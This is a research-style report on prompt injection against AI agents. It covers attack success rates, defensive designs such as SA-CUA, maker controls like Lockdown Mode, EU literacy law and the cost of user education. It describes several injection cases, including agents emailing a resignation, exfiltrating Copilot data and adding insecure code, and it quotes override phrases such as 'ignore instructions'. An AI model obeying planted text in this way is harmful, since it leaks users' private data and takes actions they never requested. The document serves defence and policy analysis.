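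A result of zero in 720 attempts on each Claude model doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, a rate of up to about 0.4% would still be plausible. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each scenario appeared ten times.

More importantly, Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not adaptive attacks on any of the models in the table. An attacker who practised on the newer models might succeed more often. The evaluation also gave all the models the same simple connection to a browser, without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions, so attacks could succeed less often in those products. OpenAI has since released a new version of its automated review.

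### Results for recent models

AI companies publish some of their own injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, in February 2026 attackers given up to 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. In June, Digital Applied (2026) reported from the system card for Claude Fable 5 that adaptive attacks on coding tasks had succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. These results suggest rapid progress, but because the two reports cover different tasks, only the comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 directly shows an improvement.

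Other system cards report similar results. Anthropic found in its safety tests of agents that Opus 5 had improved most in resisting prompt injection, with gains in coding, computer use and browsing. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 then became its most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect injection.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August results, about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models.

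The 3.77% is also far below the 19.03% that Trajectory Labs measured for the same model without review. Both figures could be right because the attacks and tasks differed, but buyers can't compare such figures directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

These injection results all come from tests of predecessors of the current leading models, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Newer models have often been harder to attack, but the older results don't measure how much protection the current ones provide.

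### Limiting what an agent can do

Least privilege and isolation can work even when the model follows an injected instruction. If the agent is logged out of the user's email, it can't send the user's messages to an attacker. If it runs in a sandbox, it can damage only the files inside. But neither is enough for a task such as sorting an inbox, which requires access to both strangers' text and private messages.

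In 2023, Willison proposed a way around this that divides the work between two models. The first plans and acts but is never given untrusted text. The second processes the untrusted text but can only respond to the first model's queries.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, applied this idea to agents that use a computer by viewing the screen and clicking, as a person does. In one example, a user wants to install a Python package (a ready-made piece of software) that prints coloured text. The name of a suitable package appears in a forum post. Because a stranger could have written the post, the system covers it before the planner receives the screen. The reading model receives the whole screen and finds the name, which must fit the format of a package name.

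The planner still can't use the name, because an attacker could have substituted a malicious package with an equally plausible name. The system therefore checks the name against something the attacker couldn't have written, such as the planner's existing knowledge of the package, and the planner can use the name only if the two match. An email address could be checked against the user's contacts. The planner also can't click on anything in a covered area.

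The researchers compared their system, SA-CUA, with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design that writes its whole plan before looking at the screen. They tested each with two planning models.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, OSWorld (36 tasks) | Ordinary tasks completed, UCM-B (99 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 5% to 46% | 58% | 91% to 92% |
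| SA-CUA | 0% | 31% to 39% | 50% to 51% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 8% | 9% to 19% |

SA-CUA is much more useful than the earlier design, but it still uses far more tokens than an unprotected agent. Successful tasks took 7.5 times as many, or 4.2 times as many when the system could reuse earlier processing. In the labelling test, SA-CUA never showed the planner any free text from strangers, but it also hid 62% to 77% of the content that was safe to show.

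SA-CUA protects the agent from outside manipulation but doesn't stop it from revealing private information by mistake. It also accepts GitHub as a source for confirming some values, even though strangers can publish there. The researchers considered accepting it necessary because some tasks would otherwise be impossible.

A strong model with ordinary safeguards may suit many users better than SA-CUA. Seip and colleagues gave ten of their harder tasks to Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic's standard service. It resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to two phishing emails by sending a sales report to an impostor each time. Ten tasks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, and the attacks were not adapted to it. But SA-CUA's loss of usefulness is hard to justify if an ordinary agent can already resist the attacks it is likely to face.

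### What software can check and what only the user knows

Software can read text that is invisible to users, and no lesson could teach them to see it. It can also check every action, and few people would check thousands of them as consistently. In Anthropic's comparison, software stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

Automated review can infer what a user wants only from what the user has said. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The review blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. If the user had asked only for "access", the mismatch would have been less obvious.

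Vague requests cause the same problem for SA-CUA. If a user tells it to follow the instructions on the screen, it has no independent way to decide which instructions are acceptable. Before the agent starts, a separate check therefore sends such requests back to the user for more detail. The unprotected agent was also easiest to attack when the request was vague, which supports OpenAI's advice to give agents specific tasks.

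A specific request doesn't help much when the planted text asks for something very similar. In one SecPO test, a user wanted a diagnosis for a patient, and the planted text asked for a plausible but wrong one. The SecPO model gave the right diagnosis, but attacks that resembled the user's task succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.6% for all attacks in that test. A review that only checked whether the agent was making a diagnosis would miss a wrong one, but a doctor who knew the patient might catch it.

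Sometimes nobody can confirm the information the agent needs. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to find and buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, but the seller's description is the only evidence of whether a laptop meets it. The agent can either trust the seller or leave the decision to the user, who may know the seller or be willing to take the risk.

Meta-SecAlign and SecPO also assume that the software can identify which text the user wrote and that the user means no harm. The first assumption fails for "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the software receives their prompts as if the user had written them.

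## Controls, defaults and advice at work and at home

At work, an administrator can set limits on an AI agent that apply to every employee. At home, the product's maker chooses the default settings, and the user has to change any that don't suit them. Private users get plenty of advice from makers and security agencies, but only some of it is easy to follow. The European Union requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but this rule doesn't protect private users or mention prompt injection.

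| | Account managed by an employer | Private account |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tool | The employer, though staff may also use their own accounts | The user |
| Who sets permissions | An administrator, within the options the maker offers | The maker, unless the user changes the defaults |
| Who watches for attacks | The maker and the employer's security team | The maker and the user |
| Who trains the user | The employer | The maker and public agencies, mostly through web pages and labels |
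| Who bears the loss | Usually the employer at first | Usually the user at first |

Some workplaces are closer to the right-hand column. A self-employed person has no administrator, and the employer's controls don't apply when an employee uses a personal account for work. Whether somebody else manages the account therefore matters more than where people use the assistant.

### What employers can control

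The most detailed official advice for workplaces is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. By that standard, an employer could let staff use an AI browser to research public websites, but not while the browser is logged in to the payroll system.

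One of the agencies' examples shows why access matters. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

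A log is therefore useful only to someone who knows what the agent should have been doing. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that organisations work out what normal use looks like and record enough to detect unusual activity. Failed attempts to use a tool are worth investigating, because an attacker will probably need several tries. Few people at home would do this, even if their assistant keeps a history of its actions.

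Employers can also control connectors, which link an assistant to other programs such as email. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence assistants and agents* recommends restricting who can switch them on and keeping a list of those in use. OpenAI lets organisations decide which features their staff can use.

Official advice also relies on human approval. The Isle of Man centre recommends that a person approve external emails, deletions, payments, permission changes and code execution. The list is sensible, but a coding agent runs code constantly, so following it strictly would produce so many approval prompts that people would stop reading them. Approval is more practical if the employer requires it for only a few kinds of action.

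### How Claude Code's default changed

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro and Max plans for individuals and its Team plan for groups at work. People who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some saw a one-time prompt with the option to switch.

Automated review stayed off by default at first for large organisations on the Enterprise plan, so that administrators could examine the change beforehand. The same applied to companies that reach Claude through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic planned to change the default for these customers about a month later. In October, when it announced that automated review would spread to other Claude apps, it promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default.

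Administrators can also override Anthropic's defaults and their own staff's choices. They can use managed settings, which apply across an organisation, to choose the default mode with `defaultMode` or remove automated review with `disableAutoMode`. They can also add rules that block certain actions even when an employee asks for them.

The extra choice may not make employees safer. If Anthropic's study of coding testers is a good guide, organisations that waited kept the weaker protection for longer, while individuals got the stronger one without having to understand it. However, an administrator may know about risks that Anthropic's tests didn't cover.

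While automated review is on, Claude Code also ignores users' standing rules that would let almost any command run. These rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use automated review and have added their own limits. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. Gusto, a software company, sends its agents' connections through an intermediary program that inspects prompts and restricts tools. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set up automated review so that it doesn't approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the feature, so they are examples of what a company can do and not evidence of common practice.

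A private user could copy the rule about messages, which takes no technical knowledge to understand. To block dangerous commands, a user has to know which commands are dangerous, and hardly anyone would build an intermediary program at home.

Even well-run companies may not follow the official advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, which companies commonly use to store customer records. This seems to conflict with the advice, unless the company has carefully limited what the agents can read.

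### What makers switch on for private users

With the October announcement, Anthropic extended automated review to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so users of these apps now see fewer approval prompts. Many of these users don't write code. Anthropic notes that its published results apply only to Claude Code, so they don't establish whether automated review works as well on emails and purchases.

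OpenAI relies more on the user's attention. Its ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase or takes other sensitive steps. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, a feature called Watch Mode makes the agent pause if the user leaves the tab. This keeps the page on the screen, but the user may not be watching it.

OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features, including the setting that gives its coding agent, Codex, access to the internet. The settings page explains what the change does and when it is appropriate. Users therefore get the information when they are deciding, which is better than expecting them to remember a lesson from months before. But they may overlook it, as most people seem to have done with HAT-Lab's one-time notice.

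### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode gives stronger protection, but users have to turn it on. OpenAI launched it for large organisations in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026) and began offering it on personal accounts in June. Willison (*OpenAI Help*, 2026) noted that these included free accounts and wrote that the mode "looks really good to me".

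Lockdown Mode works at the acting step, when an injection could make an agent send private data to an attacker. An agent can leak data just by opening a web address that contains the data. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no request to the attacker's site.

Users give up a lot of functionality with this setting. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it turns off agent mode and deep research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files and limits what connected apps can do. In the overnight email example, it would prevent the agent from sending the bank statements to the attacker, but also from answering the email.

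Planted text in an uploaded file or a stored page can still change ChatGPT's answer. The mode also leaves memory switched on, so a "Summarize with AI" button could presumably still plant a lasting recommendation. It doesn't affect Codex's internet access.

Private users can turn the mode off for a single chat. They are most likely to turn it off when they need a feature it blocks, which may be when the risk is highest. In a managed workspace, an administrator assigns the mode to particular employees, and the restrictions remain until a workspace owner removes them. The administrator also chooses which apps these employees can use. OpenAI advises against letting an app post or change anything if an attacker might be able to see the result.

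In February, OpenAI wrote that Lockdown Mode was "not necessary for most users" and gave executives and security teams as examples of people who might need it. But someone uploading medical records or a divorce agreement may also want it for an evening. They would have to know it exists, so a short lesson could lead people to better technical protection.

### Which advice an ordinary user can follow

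OpenAI lists "User education and controls" as one of six layers of protection, alongside its technical defences, expert testing and rewards for people who report flaws. The table matches common advice from OpenAI and the Isle of Man centre to the five steps of an attack: planting, reading, obeying, acting and reporting back.

| Advice | Step it addresses | Can an ordinary user follow it? |
|---|---|---|
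| Look for phrases such as "ignore instructions" | Reading | Only when the text is visible |
| Give the agent narrow instructions | Obeying | Usually, but a narrow task can still involve a stranger's text |
| Browse logged out | Acting | Yes for research, but not for email or banking |
| Keep secrets out of prompts | Acting | Yes for passwords, less easily for health or work |
| Check confirmations | Acting | Yes for an occasional payment, but not for dozens of prompts |
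| Watch the agent on sensitive sites | Acting | Only for short tasks |
| Check answers before relying on them | Reporting back | Yes for a few important facts or payments |

Nothing in the table stops an attacker from planting text. Most of the advice applies at the acting step, when the model may already have followed the planted instructions.

The most dependable advice is to browse with the agent logged out, because this takes one decision and no skill in spotting attacks. It is also the easiest advice to misapply. Logging the agent out protects someone who is comparing hotels, but people often want an agent because it can use their accounts.

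Narrow instructions are easy to give, but they make an agent less appealing. "Deal with my email" saves more effort than a list of specific requests. A user also has to know roughly what is in the inbox to write the list.

OpenAI compares watching an agent work on a banking site to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. But a user who has to watch every step of a single transfer might as well make it themselves.

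The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for everyday users* gives a simple rule for secrets: "If you wouldn't post it publicly, don't paste it into an AI tool." Taken literally, this would rule out help with most work emails. As an alternative, the centre suggests replacing private details with placeholders such as "NAME". This works well for drafting a letter, but it doesn't help when an agent reads the user's real mailbox.

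The least useful advice is to look for telltale phrases. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends teaching users and staff to be wary of prompts that ask to "ignore instructions" or "enter debug mode". This could help someone about to paste a prompt from a forum. But David C warns developers against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly, and people who look for those phrases can miss the reworded versions too.

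The Isle of Man centre also advises people on what to do after something goes wrong: stop sharing information, change passwords, turn on multi-factor authentication, call the bank if money is involved and report the problem. These steps suit someone who typed a secret into a chatbot. If a connected agent leaked the data, the user should also disconnect the agent, since a new password may not cut off an app that already has access. In such cases, the centre tells organisations to replace the agent's access tokens, the digital keys that let it into other systems, and to review what it can reach.

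### What official guidance expects people to learn

The NCSC concentrates on the people who build and run AI systems. David C wants developers to know that prompt injection exists. He also wants security teams and whoever is responsible for the risk to know that no product can remove it completely. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

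The joint guidance from the five countries tells organisations to build AI literacy among their staff but doesn't set out a course. *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists indirect prompt injection among the threats to organisations.

The Isle of Man centre gives the public the fullest explanation of the problem. It tells them that instructions can be hidden in content the AI reads, and that this matters most when the AI is connected to files or tools. A user who understands just those two points has a reason to disconnect an email account they don't need the assistant to read.

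Villanova University's *When Everyday AI Use Creates Risk* suggests teaching employees without technical jobs which tools their employer has approved, what they must never enter, what to do before uploading a file, when to report a concern, and how to tell when a tool may be following unsafe instructions. The last of these is much harder to teach because so many attacks succeed without the user noticing. Villanova sells courses on AI, so it has an interest in recommending training.

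### The EU's duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act imposes the only binding AI literacy duty that applies across a whole economy, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). The duty applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them under their own authority. It therefore covers an ordinary company whose staff use a chatbot.

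From February 2025, these organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI softened this requirement from 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

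The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the change was made because the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and created extra work, particularly for smaller companies. The amendment also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. A board of national representatives must recommend common objectives, which could eventually include prompt injection.

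For now, the law doesn't require anyone to teach people about prompt injection. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Employers have to consider what their staff already know and how they will use the AI. An employer that connects agents to staff email therefore has a much stronger reason to cover prompt injection than one that only provides a translation tool.

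Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives employers similar freedom. Its *AI literacy* suggests starting with the basics of AI and its general risks, then moving on to the particular systems a company uses and training for specific roles. None of this is compulsory, and employers don't need certificates or a standard course, but the regulator recommends that they keep records of what they have done.

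Interface proposes a more detailed scheme with three levels. Everyone would learn about risks such as invented answers, bias and leaks of private data. People who need AI for their job would also learn how their system can fail and how to check its output. Those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, such as software that assesses creditworthiness, would learn to recognise malfunctions and intervene. Prompt injection would fit into the second level, but Interface doesn't list it there.

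Private users are outside the duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the rule that people using AI for purely personal purposes have no obligations as deployers. Article 4 also doesn't require companies to teach their customers. OpenAI, for example, has to support the AI literacy of its staff and of others who work with AI on its behalf, but not of someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday.

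National regulators have only just become able to enforce Article 4. *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reported that the Commission expected them to start on 3 August 2026. That date was a week after the softer wording took effect. Private legal claims were possible before that date.

### Who bears the loss

At work, the NCSC wants a named person to be accountable for an agent before anyone connects it to real systems. DIGIT reports that this accountability should cover the decision to use the agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences. The joint guidance also tells organisations to define legal accountability in their policies. These measures give somebody with the power to restrict the agent a reason to do so, though they don't prevent a loss.

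An employer that trains nobody may also weaken its legal position. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

Individual employees may still feel responsible. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when an agent works on the company's most sensitive systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens". That is reasonable for an engineer who can read the commands, but it would be harder to expect of an office worker whose employer chose the agent, connected it to the company's email and turned off the approval prompts.

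At home, the same person usually chooses the assistant, connects it and is the first to bear any loss. OpenAI's safety advice describes ways to reduce the risk but doesn't offer refunds when an injection succeeds. The Isle of Man centre tells people to contact their bank, which may be able to stop a payment but can't recover a leaked document. The AI Act leaves EU consumer protection and product safety law in force, so a user may have a claim against the maker, but they would first have to discover that planted text had caused the loss.

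## Arguments for and against relying on user education

Users can stop some attacks that software misses, because they know what they asked for and choose what an agent can access. But their attention is limited, they see nothing suspicious in many attacks, and advice can become a way to blame them for a product's flaws. The value of education also depends heavily on what it teaches. In the worked example below, halving people's exposure to attacks prevents about three times as many harmful events as doubling the share of attacks they stop.

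### What users know and control

The basic argument for user education is that as long as some attacks get past technical protections, somebody has to catch them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although models have become much harder to attack since then.

Sometimes the user is in the best position to stop an attack. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user asked the agent in Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent found a malicious email in the inbox, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. A developer can't ban resignation letters, because some people want to send one. But almost anyone who saw the letter in an approval prompt would reject it. Automated review could probably have stopped it too, since resigning is so far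 from the user's request.

Both software and people have more trouble when the planted text asks for something close to the task. In one test of the SecPO model, 140 attacks still succeeded, and Chen and colleagues report that the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of them. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and a project file falsely stated that the tests also required new code with weak security. The agent made the repair and added the code. The user knew they hadn't asked for the extra code, but they had little reason to look for it because the repair worked.

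Users also decide which tools to combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out, because together these let an attacker who controls the text steal the data. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of flaw, and says the makers promptly fixed almost all of them. But when a user connects tools from several makers, no single maker controls the combination.

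This is probably the best argument for education, but it puts a heavy burden on users. Two months later, in a post about Claude's Chrome extension, Willison wrote that it isn't reasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about these risks. The two views are compatible, because people may need to understand risks that most of them can't reasonably be expected to work out for themselves.

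Finally, users can report attacks, which helps developers protect other people. However, a model that OpenAI trained to search for prompt injections found methods that neither human testers nor outside reports had revealed. User reports are therefore most useful for attacks that are already in use and leave visible signs.

### Attacks that give the user nothing to notice

Fortune (2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the user didn't have to click on anything. The attacker sent a harmless-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot read it while scanning the inbox in the background, collected sensitive information from internal files and concealed where the instructions had come from. Researchers at the company Aim Security took about three months to find the flaw, so it's hard to see how a short course could have taught an employee to detect it.

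Li and colleagues, who ran the HAT-Lab experiment, argue that the critical failure in such cases is that a trusted delegate acts maliciously, not that the user believes something false. Correcting users' beliefs helps only if it changes a decision they get to make.

Supporters of education can reply that the decision may come earlier, when somebody connects the assistant to the files. This is a good reply for people who manage their own accounts, but in a workplace an administrator often makes that choice, and teaching the rest of the staff wouldn't affect it.

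### Herley's argument about the cost of advice

Security advice takes time from everyone who follows it, but it benefits only the people who would otherwise have become victims. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, concludes that people who ignore such advice are often behaving rationally. If a fraction *p* of users suffer an attack each year, each victim loses *H*, and the advice lowers *p* by Δ*p*, then the advice is worthwhile for users as a group only if

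cost of the advice per user < Δ*p* × *H*

Herley compared the time users lose to phishing with the time they would spend guarding against it. About 0.37% of users became victims each year, and Herley assumed that each spent 10 hours sorting out the problem, which averages 2.2 minutes a year across all users. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as much as it would save even if it prevented every attack. Herley also estimated US phishing losses at only 33 cents per internet user per year, and banks usually refunded them.

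These figures are old, but the reasoning applies well to a threat as rare as prompt injection. Herley also found no evidence that browser warnings about security certificates, which help confirm a website's identity, had ever saved anyone from harm. People who dismissed these warnings had learned from experience that they were false alarms, as users do with most approval prompts.

The best reply is that the average loss, *H*, could be much larger for an AI agent. Nobody can undo the leak of a medical record the way a bank can refund a stolen payment. A rare attack can justify some effort if the average loss is high enough. Herley himself complained that advisers quote the worst possible loss without knowing the average. Nobody has measured *p* or *H* for prompt injection in everyday use, so neither side can settle the argument with data.

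Some evidence also suggests that people respond sensibly to risks they understand. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, recruited 150 people to use a simulated bank account containing up to $5 of real money. They told each person how likely a hack was and how much protection a second login step would give. About half of the decisions were rational, meaning that the person used the extra step only when its expected benefit exceeded the value of their time. People made rational decisions more often when the risk was higher.

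Users of AI assistants don't get a stated probability, so they would probably do worse. Redmiles and colleagues also calculated that urging everybody to be secure can cost more than it saves, while encouraging people with higher risks or lower costs can bring a net benefit. Herley likewise favours teaching people who are in particular danger. For prompt injection, that would mean teaching people who connect agents to their accounts, but not those who only chat.

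### Whether advice shifts the blame

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) studied how people handled passwords at work, using 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews. Half of the respondents admitted writing passwords down, and the rest left the question blank. One employee blamed a rule requiring a new password every month. Adams and Sasse blamed rules that didn't fit people's work, along with poor explanations of the danger, whereas security departments tended to see users as careless.

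AI companies may be creating a similar conflict when they advise against broad requests, since much of an agent's appeal is that users can hand it a whole job. Schneier (2016), in *Security Design*, similarly argues that the industry can't train people not to click on links after two decades of teaching them to do so. He wants designers to "stop trying to fix the user" and build security that works with people's actual behaviour. Platt (2011), in *Don't Get Me Started*, concludes more bluntly from Herley's paper that developers are at fault if they give instructions they should know people won't follow.

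Companies can also attach warnings to products that aren't ready. OODA Loop's *Critics scoff after Microsoft warns AI feature can infect machines* reports that Microsoft warned users that an experimental Windows agent could infect their devices and steal their data. Critics asked why technology companies release such features before they can contain the dangers. The warning lets cautious people leave the agent off, but it could also help the company argue later that anyone who turned the agent on had accepted the risk.

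Adams and Sasse themselves provide the best answer to this objection, because they wanted users to get more training. The security departments they studied told staff as little as possible, so staff came up with their own theories about security. One employee thought a stranger was unlikely to guess a family surname used as a password. If AI companies stopped explaining prompt injection, users would still suffer losses from it and would be less able to avoid them.

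Teaching people about a danger also doesn't have to make them liable for it. Herley cites a US rule, Regulation E, that limits a customer's liability for unauthorised bank transfers to $50 if they report the loss within two days of discovering it. The limit applies even if the customer wrote their PIN on their card. Lawmakers could protect users of AI agents in a similar way. The existing rule may not protect them, since a bank might argue that a customer who connected an agent had authorised its payments.

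### A simple model of the layers

A short calculation shows how much the user's contribution depends on the other layers of protection:

expected harmful events = tasks × exposure × attack success rate × (1 − share the user stops)

Exposure here is the share of tasks in which the agent reads planted text and has the access the attacker needs. The table assumes one million tasks.

| Situation | Exposure | Attack success rate | Share users stop | Harmful events |
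|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users stop nothing | 1 in 1,000 | 19.03% | 0% | 190 |
| Users stop some attacks | 1 in 1,000 | 19.03% | 13.6% | 164 |
| Users stop twice as many | 1 in 1,000 | 19.03% | 27.2% | 139 |
| Exposure falls by half | 1 in 2,000 | 19.03% | 13.6% | 82 |
| The model resists better | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 0% | 0.9 |

Doubling the share of attacks that users stop prevents only 26 events, because users still miss nearly three-quarters of the attacks. Halving exposure prevents 82. To match that by spotting attacks, users would have to stop 56.8% of them, more than four times as many as in the starting case. With the more resistant model, fewer than one attack would succeed even if users did nothing, so they have almost nothing left to prevent.

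The inputs come from different tests, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts. The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that coding testers refused in Anthropic's study. The success rates come from Trajectory Labs' tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and recent Claude models, both without automated review. A rate near 19% is not unusual. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average of 19.6% across 19 models, though some are several years old.

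The exposure rate of 1 in 1,000 tasks is an assumption, and it is probably too high for ordinary browsing. Khodayari and Acharya found planted text on about eight web pages in a million, so an agent would have to read about 125 pages per task to reach that rate. Their count doesn't cover email, where exposure could be higher.

The formula also assumes that users have the same chance of stopping every attack. This assumption fails when attacks succeed covertly, especially without an approval prompt. If half of the successful attacks gave users no chance to intervene, users who stopped 13.6% of the others would leave 177 harmful events instead of 164. Users would have to stop twice that percentage to bring the total back to 164, and even stopping all the attacks they could would leave 95. Lee and colleagues found that about five in six successful attacks were covert in one test on Gemini 2.5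 Flash, but fewer than one in ten were in a test on Llama 3.3 70B.

### What a 15-minute lesson would cost

Herley's reasoning can show when a lesson would be worth users' time. Suppose each user gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year, or about three a day. A million tasks a year would then come from 1,000 people, and giving them all a 15-minute lesson would take 250 hours of their time. At Herley's value of $14.50 an hour, that time is worth $3,625.

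| Attack success rate | Effect of the lesson | Events prevented | Lesson time per event prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.03% | Users stop twice as many attacks | 26 | 9.7 hours |
| 19.03% | Exposure falls by half | 82 | 3.0 hours |
| 0.09% | Users stop twice as many attacks | 0.12 | about 2,000 hours |
| 0.09% | Exposure falls by half | 0.39 | about 640 hours |

If a victim loses 10 hours to an injection, as Herley assumed for phishing, a lesson that doubles the users' share roughly breaks even with the weaker model. With the stronger model, either lesson would be worthwhile only if the average harm were very large.

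No trial shows that 15 minutes of teaching can achieve either effect. If the lesson raised the share that users stop by only 1.7 percentage points, the benefit found in the UC San Diego Health phishing trial, it would prevent about three events, or one for every 77 hours of lessons. For people who give their agents only 100 tasks a year, the 9.7 hours per prevented event would become 97, which is another reason to teach heavy users first.

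### Spotting attacks compared with limiting access

User education takes time beyond the lesson itself, because someone who has learned to spot attacks has to look for them in every task. If that takes an extra 10 seconds per task, the 1,000 users spend another 2,778 hours a year. Preventing one event then takes about 117 hours with the weaker model. Ten seconds is a modest guess, since the clearest prompts Hossain and colleagues tested took about 17 seconds longer to answer than the ordinary ones.

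Limiting the agent's access can take a single decision, and it works even if the planted text is invisible, but it makes the agent less useful. If working around the limits takes each user a minute a week, that adds up to about 14 hours per event prevented. This is still far less than 117 hours, but somebody who has to do an hour of email by hand every week would lose much more time for the same protection.

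People may also find this kind of protection easier to keep up. *Examining the adoption and abandonment of security, privacy, and identity theft protection* describes a survey of 902 US adults about 30 protective practices. Practices that need little effort once set up were more popular than those that require repeated action, such as entering a second login code. But practices that people only had to remember were also popular, so the survey doesn't prove that a one-time change always lasts better than a habit.

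Email remains the hardest case because the agent has to read strangers' messages alongside private ones and often needs to send replies. As a compromise for browsing, OpenAI suggests logging the agent in only to the sites a task requires.

Makers could also limit access without relying on users to remember. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more power over the user's files than the stranger does. This would protect users who had never been taught about manipulation, though they would still need a way to restore the agent's privileges for legitimate work.

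Limiting an agent's access doesn't prevent manipulated answers. An agent that isn't logged in to any account can still recommend a bad investment because of text on a web page. The user then has to check the answer against an independent source. Doing this for every answer would fail Herley's test, but half an hour of checking before investing $10,000 could easily be worth it.
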